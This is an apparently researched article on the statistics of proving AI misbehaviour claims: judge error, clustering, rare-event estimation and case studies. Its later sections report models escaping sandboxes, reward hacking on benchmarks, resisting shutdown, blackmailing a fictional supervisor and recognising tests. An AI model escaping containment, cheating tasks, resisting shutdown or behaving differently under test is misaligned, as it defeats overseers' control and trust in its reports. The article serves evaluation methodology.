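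A judge can agree closely with human labellers and still be unreliable. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 99% of the time. The rubric may also be wrong. For DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios that test whether a model deceives people, the reported agreement with human labels was 97.1%. Gupta and colleagues found that in 27 of the scenarios, at least one version of the prompt omitted a fact that the judge's instructions relied on. In one, a client asks the model to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation. Only the judge is told that the client never made the donation, so an honest model could fail.

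### Runs that resemble one another

Those 900 coherent answers came from only eight questions, so they carry much less information than 900 answers to different questions. If a charge covers many scenarios, and the model misbehaves often in some and never in others, one bad run is a sign that other runs of the same scenario are more likely to be bad, which statisticians call *clustering*.

The *intraclass correlation*, r, is the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. It is 0 if the misbehaviour rate is the same in every scenario, and 1 if each scenario always gives the same result. With m runs of each scenario, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by the *design effect*:

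1 + (m − 1)r

The 1 is the run's own variance, and each of the other m − 1 runs of the same scenario adds r. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would provide the same information.

Suppose the reviewer tests ten scenarios with ten runs each and r is 0.3. For example, the model might misbehave in 37% of runs in about a quarter of all scenarios and never in the rest, for an average rate of 10%. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so the 100 runs provide about as much information as 27 independent runs. The interval's width grows with the square root of the design effect, so it should be nearly twice as wide as it would be if the runs were independent.

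A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when AI answers name particular people, collected 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt. The correlation was 0.26, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 for AI agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. Those figures are for correct answers and may not apply to misbehaviour, but at 0.77 the 100 runs would give only about as much information as 13 independent runs.

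Ignoring clustering can lead to both false accusations and missed violations. Suppose the tolerated rate of 1% is an average across scenarios, and the model misbehaves half the time in 2% of them and never in the others. If the reviewer draws a new scenario for each of the 52 runs, the risk of a false accusation is still 1.5%. If the reviewer draws four scenarios and runs each 13 times, the risk is 7.7%, because a single bad scenario nearly always produces enough misbehavior for an accusation. Now suppose a fifth of scenarios are bad, so the average rate is 10%. The power falls from 90% with 52 scenarios to 59% with four, because there is a 41% chance that all four are harmless.

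If the reviewer has already made repeated runs, *clustered standard errors* can correct the interval without a guess at r. Miller gives the formula

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (x_i − x̄)(x_j − x̄) )

where SE is the ordinary standard error, x_i is 1 for a misbehaving run and 0 for a clean one, and x̄ is the average. The sum covers every ordered pair of different runs from the same scenario. If such runs tend to be on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

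The method is unreliable with few scenarios. *GYROval* (2026) puts the usual minimum at about 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20, tests designed for a 5% risk of error have an actual risk of 8% to 12%. When Bowyer and colleagues compared several methods on simulated clustered data, only a Bayesian model that gives each group of questions its own success rate had the right coverage at all sample sizes.

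The simulation that corrects for clustering can also account for the judge's errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. The analysis drew whole papers at random, with replacement, drew plausible values for the judge's error rates, and used those values in the Rogan-Gladen correction. It repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A reviewer could do the same with scenarios in place of papers.

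Clustering also limits the benefit of asking the same AI judge several times and taking the majority vote, because a judge that misreads a transcript once will probably misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to such votes. Five votes with a correlation of 0.5 give less information than two independent votes.

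### Why more seeds don't help

A large number of runs may not make up for a small number of scenarios. The table shows the effect of adding runs when r is 0.3.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.3 |

However many runs the reviewer makes, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of scenarios divided by r. Ten thousand seeds in one scenario measure the rate there almost perfectly but give no information about how the rate varies between scenarios. If the model misbehaves in half of those runs, it might do the same in every scenario, or the watchdog might have found the only one where it misbehaves.

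If the total number of runs is fixed, the reviewer should therefore use as many scenarios as possible. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, where differences between tasks account for most of the variation, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% smaller than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

If the accusation concerns a single scenario, the design effect doesn't apply, and repeated runs of that scenario are the evidence the reviewer needs. A report can mislead readers if it switches between claims about one scenario and claims about many without saying so.

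Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found an example in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 2 model. The company tested 328 harmful prompts with five answers each, and reported four cases in which the model gave an answer worse than a standard refusal. Four prompts in 328 give a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of such prompts that can produce a bad answer. That interval doesn't measure how often users would receive a bad answer, and the documentation doesn't give the number of bad answers among the 1,640. If one bad answer was enough to count a prompt, anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2% of the answers could have been bad.

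### From the test to real use

A test measures only how the accused model behaves under the test's conditions, even with a perfect judge and thousands of independent scenarios. If the developer replaces the model, the old interval describes a model that customers no longer use. Changing the temperature can matter as much, as it did for the toy refund agent.

The mix of tasks may also differ between the test and real use. Suppose an agent deletes files in 10% of runs when the disk is full, and the disk is full in 1% of real tasks. Those tasks add 0.1 percentage points to the overall deletion rate, and the test doesn't measure the rate in the other 99%. The watchdog can therefore claim an overall rate of at least 0.1%, but a developer can't use a test with no deletions in the same scenario to put a useful upper bound on the overall rate. Kaur makes the general point that without some assumption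 linking the test to real use, zero harmful results in a test place no limit on the rate in use.

In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates in real use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a newer one write the next reply. From these replies, they predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates. Over three releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

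The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the software in their test and in the real service. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A reviewer of an accusation should therefore test the product customers use, rather than a reconstruction of it, whenever possible.

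A model's misbehaviour rate can change even when its version stays the same. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that time. The reviewer should date the result and repeat the test if the verdict will be relied on for long.

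Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversation logs, but they can do something similar with public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This may be accurate enough to distinguish a 1% rate from a 10% rate, but not from a 2% rate.

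Agents are harder to test realistically because they act on files and services that the reviewer may have to imitate. Williams and colleagues used another AI to simulate the tools and gave it the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to real services. An AI that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing. When the simulating AI had none of these aids, that figure was only 11.6%.

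Finally, the model may recognise the test. GPT-5.2 classified as tests at least 98.9% of runs in every group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a model may misbehave more than in real use if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, and less if it suspects a test of its alignment.

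## How can a behaviour too rare for ordinary sampling be proven?

Suppose a watchdog claims that a model deletes a user's files once in a million runs. A reviewer would need about three million fresh runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one deletion. Those runs would cost $30,000 at one cent each, or $150 million at $50 each. Measuring the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take about 100 million runs, because the reviewer would need to see about 100 deletions.

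Such a rare behaviour can still matter. If a model deletes someone's files once in a million uses, and people use it a million times a day, this happens once a day on average. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day.

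Many prompts seem able to produce rare misbehaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers sampled per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

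The main alternatives to drawing very many samples use the probabilities that a model computes for each token. Yes-or-no labels leave out this information. A judge gives two harmless answers the same label, even if the model was a thousand times more likely to misbehave in one case than in the other.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the probability that one answer to it shows the behaviour. For an accusation about a single prompt, this is the misbehaviour rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured elicitation probabilities for many prompts and used the highest ones to predict the highest value in a much larger set of prompts.

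They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then take the ten prompts with the highest scores. For each one, they work out what share of all the tested prompts scored at least as high, and they fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share, and a and b are the slope and intercept of the line. To forecast the worst prompt among 100,000, Jones and colleagues put n = 100,000 into the equation, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value approximately follows one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel.

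Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−5. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. If it keeps shrinking by a sixth with every further factor of ten, the worst prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 1 in 15,000, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 3,000. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the paper, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down.

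Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 AI-written prompts for each. In most of these tests, they chose one harmful sentence in advance and computed the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. The calculation takes one pass through the network, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information.

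Forecasts for the worst of 90,000 prompts, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes and models tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of well over 1,000 on average.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts instead of the ten worst. A developer deciding whether to release a model should worry most about forecasts that are too low. Forecasts that are too high matter more for an accusation, because a method that is too high in about two-thirds of cases is biased against the accused model.

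A second set of tests covered actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Jones and colleagues varied the instructions given to the model and measured how likely it was to choose the misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. In the harder cases, where no instructions in the small sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, their forecasts were off by 14 points on average, compared with 18 for the log-normal method.

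A forecast of this kind can justify investigating an accusation, but it is weak proof. It depends on ten prompts, has no confidence interval, and assumes that the tested prompts come from the same distribution as those in real use. Jones and colleagues checked it only on sets up to about a thousand times larger than the sample. It also doesn't help with an accusation about one scenario, because it predicts how prompts differ from each other and needs each prompt's own probability as an input.

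### Sampling from a worse model

*Importance sampling* estimates the rate for a single prompt. The reviewer draws outputs from an altered version of the accused model that misbehaves much more often, and then corrects for the alteration. Let P(x) be the probability that the accused model produces output x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model does. After k outputs from the altered model, the estimate is

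p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(x_i) × P(x_i) / Q(x_i)

where h is 1 if the judge labels the output as misbehaviour and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/Q is the output's *weight*. If the altered model produces an output 1,000 times as often as the accused model does, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a case. The estimate is correct on average, provided that the altered model can produce every misbehaving output that the accused model can.

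Suppose the accused model can misbehave in only two ways, A and B:

| Output | Accused model | Altered model | Weight | Expected cases in 1,000 runs | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in a million | 10% | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.001 |
| B | 4 in a million | 5% | 0.00008 | 50 | 0.004 |

Dividing the total weight of 0.005 by 1,000 runs gives 5 in a million, which is the true rate. The standard error is about 0.55 in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 16 million runs to be as precise.

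Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs. They used very small models whose output was deterministic, so all the randomness came from the inputs. They chose target outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with more than four billion runs. With about 65,000 runs, importance sampling was more accurate than ordinary sampling and than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity. But they point out that importance sampling will probably fail if the search can't find any input that triggers the behaviour.

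Angell and colleagues applied the method to whole answers from ordinary chat models. To build the altered model, they compared the network's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it makes the model refuse less. They also mixed in some of the original model's probabilities at each token, and could switch back to the original model after a certain number of tokens. After the switch, P and Q are the same for every token and cancel out, so only the tokens before it affect the weight.

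A stronger alteration produces more misbehaviour, but it also makes the outputs less like the accused model's and the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues therefore used a tenth of the requests to search for the settings that should give the most precise estimates.

Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. For a rate of about 1 in 10,000, 500 outputs were enough, whereas 500 ordinary outputs would have only a 5% chance of including a single harmful one. However, they compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary outputs per request and left out requests where none of those outputs was harmful. A request with a rate of one in a million would be left out 99% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method works for rates near 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, but it hardly tests the method at one in a million.

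Angell and colleagues also found that the exact wording of a request strongly affects the rate of harmful answers. They had another AI rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewrite. The first figure was too low to check by sampling, but they confirmed that some of the worst rewrites produced harmful answers much sooner. A reviewer who paraphrases a watchdog's prompt may therefore be testing a different claim from the one the watchdog made.

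### How a few large weights mislead

Suppose the accused model in the example can also misbehave in a third way, C, with a probability of 20 in a million. The altered model produces C only once in 10,000 runs, because the alteration encouraged A and B instead. The true rate of misbehaviour is now 25 in a million. The weight of C is 0.2, which is 2,500 times the weight of B.

Almost every estimate from a 1,000-run batch is far from the true rate, although the estimates are correct on average. In 90% of batches, C doesn't appear at all, and the estimate is about 5 in a million, a fifth of the true rate. The standard error still looks small in these batches because the reviewer calculates it from the outputs that did appear. In about 9% of batches, C appears once and adds 200 in a million, which makes the estimate about eight times too high.

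A common check is the *effective sample size*, calculated from the weights w of the misbehaving outputs:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

It equals the number of misbehaving outputs if they all have the same weight, and falls towards 1 if a single output dominates. It is about 76 for a batch with only A and B. One C lowers it to 1.05, which is a sign that the reviewer should not trust the estimate. The other 90% of batches contain no C, so the reviewer sees no such sign.

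This happened when Liu and colleagues tested Angell and colleagues' method on different requests, with 1,024 outputs per batch. For one request, ordinary sampling gave a rate of 0.25%, while importance sampling gave 0.57% with an effective sample size of 1.0. For another, with a rate of 2.6%, the average importance-sampling estimate was 31% too low, although an ordinary batch of the same size would typically have been off by only about 19%. Importance sampling is therefore not worth using when a behaviour is common enough to measure with ordinary runs. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and repeated each test only five times, but their results show why a reviewer should ask for the weights as well as the estimate.

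A watchdog can exploit large weights. In the example with C, it can repeat the batch until C appears, which takes only about ten tries on average, and then submit an estimate eight times too high. Importance sampling therefore needs seeds drawn after the plan is fixed, as an ordinary test does.

### Other ways to save runs

Liu and colleagues' own method, *weighted ensemble sampling*, draws every token from the accused model, without altering it. The method starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. If a half-written answer looks likely to turn into misbehaviour, the method copies it and divides its weight among the copies. It drops some of the answers that look less likely to misbehave and passes their weight to similar ones. The final estimate is the total weight of the misbehaving answers, and it is correct on average even if the method is bad at predicting which answers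 will misbehave.

On a small story-writing model that produced about 1.2 toxic stories per 100,000, the best version of the method needed about half as many runs as ordinary sampling, a modest improvement. The method also helps if the two sides later dispute the rubric. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of a toxic story after the runs, importance-sampling estimates based on the old outputs were up to 61% too low, because the altered model had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. Most of the weighted-ensemble estimates stayed within a few percent of the reference rate.

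A newer method mixes the accused model with an altered one in different proportions. Where misbehaviour is common enough to count, the logarithm of its rate falls roughly in a straight line as the accused model's share rises. If the rate is 10%, 1% and 0.1% at shares of 40%, 60% and 80%, extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 0.01% for the accused model alone.

In a test on Qwen 3 4B, this matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs and outperformed importance sampling. But the test measured how well each method sorted harmful requests into those the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs and those it wouldn't. A method can rank requests well and still get their rates wrong. The straight line is also only an observed pattern. If the accused model misbehaves in a way that the altered one doesn't, as with C, mixing in more of the altered model won't reveal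 it.

### Adding up exact probabilities

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. However, a reviewer who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate exactly how much each failure contributes to the rate. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Different complete outputs can't both occur in the same run, so their probabilities add up. The sum for any list of misbehaving outputs can't be more than the total for all of them, which is the misbehaviour rate:

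p ≥ P(x_1) + P(x_2) + … + P(x_m)

If a watchdog submits 40 different misbehaving outputs, each with a probability of one in a million, the model's misbehaviour rate is at least 4 in 100,000. This is a proof rather than an estimate, so it has no confidence level and no risk of a false accusation. The reviewer can check it by running each output through the accused model once, multiplying its token probabilities, and adding the 40 results. This takes 40 passes instead of hundreds of thousands of sampling runs.

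The watchdog can find the outputs by any method, including running the model a billion times, altering its internals, choosing the seeds or writing the outputs by hand. Handpicking bad seeds doesn't inflate the result, because each output counts only for its own probability, and the total can't exceed the true rate. But the watchdog can still choose the scenario, and the bound applies only to that scenario.

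The list must not count any output twice. Two seeds that produce the same text count as one output. If the misbehaviour is complete after the first 30 tokens, the watchdog can list just those tokens, and their probability includes every possible continuation. It can't then list any of those continuations separately.

Nazeri and colleagues automated the search. Their program treats all possible answers as a tree that branches at each token. It repeatedly extends the branch that looks most promising, judging by the branch's probability and how closely the network's internal activity resembles that of harmful answers. When the judge labels a branch as harmful, the program adds that branch's probability to the bound and moves on. If the program chooses branches poorly, the search is slower and the bound is lower, but the bound is still valid.

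They tested this on three small open models with a budget of 1,000 tokens per search. The highest bound was about 1.3 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, so its Clopper-Pearson interval ran from 0% to 10%. Judging by the upper limit, that budget covered only about 35 ordinary answers, which made ordinary sampling a weak baseline. Some of the other bounds were as low as 10^−34, which proves that misbehaviour is possible but doesn't show that it is frequent enough to worry about.

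A small lower bound doesn't clear the model, because the search may have missed most of the misbehaviour. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that also computes an upper bound. The program always extends the most probable unfinished answer, and it tracks the total probability of answers the judge has passed, answers the judge has failed and answers still unresolved. If 90% has passed, 0.3% has failed and 9.7% is unresolved, the misbehaviour rate is between 0.3% and 10%. The bounds are valid whenever the search stops. On tests for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text, the program proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based method did with the same budget. To clear a model of a one-in-a-million behaviour, though, it would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability, which is rarely practical for long answers.

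### What an exact bound requires

The reviewer needs the accused model's token probabilities under the sampling settings customers use. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the bound from about 4 × 10^−19 to 6 × 10^−7. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open model. For a closed model, the reviewer usually needs the developer's help and has to trust its figures, even though its own model is accused. Rounding differences between servers also change the probabilities slightly, so a bound just above the tolerated rate isn't reliable evidence.

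*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that needs only the model's answers. The researchers generate random prompts, keep about a tenth of them, those with the worst answers, and make small changes to those prompts to find worse ones. If they do this three times, and half of the final prompts reach the target, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. They used this method on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find prompts that cause extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the rate applies to their artificial prompts, not to real use. The method also needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as the length of an answer. If an agent hasn't deleted a file, there is no measure of how close it came to doing so.

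The judge has to be right about every output on the list. Nazeri and colleagues mostly used lists of forbidden words, which could also flag a harmless answer that mentions one. A person can read all 40 outputs. If ten turn out to be harmless, the bound falls from 4 to 3 in 100,000.

For agents, the tools may add randomness that the token probabilities don't include. If each of the 40 runs depends on a web search returning a particular page, which happens 5% of the time, the true bound is 2 in a million, not 40 in a million. If the tools always respond in the same way, for example because the reviewer restores the same disk before each run, the bound needs no correction. Importance sampling avoids this problem. Angell and colleagues' formula for conversations with several turns includes only the model's own probabilities. The user's probabilities cancel out because the accused and altered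 models face the same user, and the tools' probabilities cancel out for the same reason. But the weights become more uneven as the runs get longer, and Angell and colleagues haven't tested the formula on agents.

Length is an even greater problem for exact bounds. If each token has a probability of 90%, a particular 20-token sequence has a probability of 12%, a 100-token sequence about 1 in 38,000, and a 1,000-token sequence about 10^−46. Many models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they act, so even a long list of complete runs may prove almost nothing.

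Wadhwa and colleagues handle reasoning by sampling what the model writes as it reasons, then computing bounds on the probability of each kind of answer that could follow. A reviewer could do the same with an agent by making 1,000 fresh runs up to the point where it chooses a command, then computing the probability in each run that it chooses to delete the files. If these probabilities average one in a million, the reviewer has an estimate of the deletion rate at that point without seeing a deletion. But the estimate is no longer a proof. It will usually be too low if deletions follow only from a rare line of reasoning, and a watchdog that chooses the seeds can bias it again.

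## How well do published accusations meet these standards?

Published accusations against AI models usually rest on more than one recording. Researchers run a scenario many times and report a percentage, and the reader has to work out what that percentage supports. Four findings from 2025 and 2026 show how difficult this can be:

| Finding | Reported rate | Scenarios | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
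| Claude models escape a sandbox | 3.1% to 39%, depending on the model | More than 1,800 | Older and newer Claude models |
| AI agents cheat on tasks | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model | 25 | Models from several companies |
| Models resist shutdown | 88% to 95% for three of 13 models | One task, with varied instructions | The same task with clearer instructions |
| Models blackmail a supervisor | Most models, even with no assigned goal | A fictional company, in several versions | The same story without a conflict of goals |

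### Is 3.1% better than 3.3%?

A *sandbox* is a closed environment that keeps an agent away from other files and systems. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported results from more than 1,800 scenarios run in a deliberately weakened sandbox. In most scenarios, the model could solve its task only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

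The article doesn't mention a plan fixed in advance, a judge or the number of runs per scenario. If Anthropic ran 1,800 scenarios once each, 3.1% would be 56 escapes, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 2.4% to 4.0%. Opus 5.5's 3.3% would be 59 escapes, with an interval of 2.5% to 4.2%. Even if 3.1% and 3.3% were the true rates, Opus 5.5 would look safer in a second test of that size about 35% of the time.

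The formula for comparing two models gives the number of runs that would separate them with 80% power:

7.85 × (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967) / 0.002² ≈ 120,000

That is 120,000 independent runs of each model, or about 68 for every scenario. Comparing the two models scenario by scenario would reduce this to about 60,000 runs of each if their results had a correlation of 0.5. The published figures are not enough to tell which model escapes less often.

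About two dozen runs of each model, however, would be enough to distinguish Mythos 5's 39% from 3.1%. The difference would still be clear even if the 1,800 scenarios were variations on 50 basic ones and every variation gave the same result as its original.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to have behaved well only because it couldn't find the way out, since Mythos 5 often found it and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in another of Anthropic's tests. A more troubling possibility is that the new model recognises the test. It said it suspected it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic could check by removing whatever makes the scenarios look artificial and seeing whether the rate rises.

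Anthropic is also accusing its own product, so, unlike a watchdog, it gains from scenarios that its newest model passes. Publishing the result of every run would let outsiders calculate the intervals and make the scenario-by-scenario comparison themselves.

The same model can misbehave at very different rates in different settings. Mythos 5.1 escaped in 21% of the sandbox scenarios, but when Anthropic monitored its own use of the model, it found misbehaviour such as disabling checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. These figures don't conflict, because the behaviours differ, a completion is a single output rather than a whole run, and Anthropic built the sandbox scenarios to make escape tempting. Both figures come from Anthropic, but a watchdog could quote the first and the company the second.

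### Twenty-five ways to cheat

In early December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. One of them measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

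The coverage doesn't give the number of runs, but 0.8% can't come from running each of the 25 scenarios once, because one cheat in 25 runs is already 4%. If every run got a yes-or-no label, it takes at least 118 runs to get a share that rounds to 0.8%. If there were 125 runs, five per scenario, and GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in one of them, the 95% interval would be 0.02% to 4.4%, which includes the Claude models' 4.1%.

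More runs would narrow that interval, but there would still be only 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one of them and never in the other 24 would score 4%. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.3, as in the earlier examples of clustering, 25 scenarios can never provide more information than about 83 independent runs. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% would then be about 1.4 standard errors, while the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% would be almost eight. So the tracker is good evidence that Grok 4.7 cheats more than the Claude models on tasks of this kind, but weak evidence about the order at the top.

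The nonprofit Center for AI Safety recently developed a second benchmark, CheatBench, which also counts shortcuts such as looking up a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives Opus 5.5 the lowest rate, 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Any OpenAI model on CheatBench must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time, although OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places on Gray Swan's tracker. Both benchmarks could be right, because each measures cheating in its own scenarios.

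Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the cheating. A business that adds this instruction needs a new measurement, because the charge applies to the model together with its instructions.

An accused model's safeguards also count as part of the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. Gray Swan's 4.1% and the sandbox test's 3.1% therefore come from closely related systems, but neither figure confirms the other, because the tests count different acts. The similar numbers are probably a coincidence.

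Gray Swan's results include a useful comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate was 0.8%, which shows that a capable model can get through these scenarios almost without cheating, and that the instructions were not so confusing that any model would appear to cheat. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it funds the public evaluations independently and controls the findings. Nick Winter of Gray Swan told Fakti.bg, in *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, that the field needs evidence "that can be verified and challenged". To verify or challenge the results, readers need the number of runs and cheats in each scenario.

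### A high rate with an innocent explanation

Some rates are so high that sampling error hardly matters. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

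The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. With only 100 runs, a rate of 88% would still have a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 94%, so a few unlucky draws could not explain the result.

A member of the research team has said that the behaviour appeared in roughly the second setup they tried, and that readers are right to ask how much searching went into such a finding. Reviewers need this information, though a record made at the time would make it more convincing.

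Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, then investigated why models resist. They built a similar scenario and ran Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions:

| What happens in the scenario | Share of runs that comply |
|---|---|
| The shutdown warning comes without notice, in the middle of the problems | 7% |
| The instructions mention that a warning may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
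| The instructions put shutdown above every other instruction and explain how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown also means that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the last problem | 100% |

Their definition of compliance was stricter than Schlatter and colleagues'. The model had to run the command immediately, so a run failed if the model first looked at a file or tried to submit its answers early.

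In the first condition, the model failed to comply in 93% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 91% to 95%. Repeating the measurement would give about the same result, but the interval contains no information about the cause. The model had two instructions, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and nothing indicated which took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda specified the priority, the model complied in all 1,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on the remaining rate of noncompliance at 0.3%.

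Gemini's written reasoning fits this explanation. When it failed to comply, it usually wrote about needing to finish the task or save its progress. In a third of the non-compliant runs in the first condition, it also wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. In the second condition, the share was 89%. (Another copy of Gemini did the classifying, and people checked a sample.)

A defender can cherry-pick too, and by trying enough wordings will probably find one that makes any given misbehaviour disappear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda rewrote their instructions after reading Gemini's reasoning, but they then tested the final wording on o3 and o4-mini, which they had not used to develop it, and both models complied in all 500 runs. The last condition in the table is even less open to this objection, because it used the original instructions and changed only the timing.

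Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation may not cover every model. They did not test Grok 4, which behaved differently from GPT-5 and o3 in Schlatter and colleagues' experiments. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time with a clearer version, and its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Rajamanoharan and Nanda also found that Schlatter and colleagues' clarified wordings worked less well than their own, so part of the disagreement between the two teams is about prompts.

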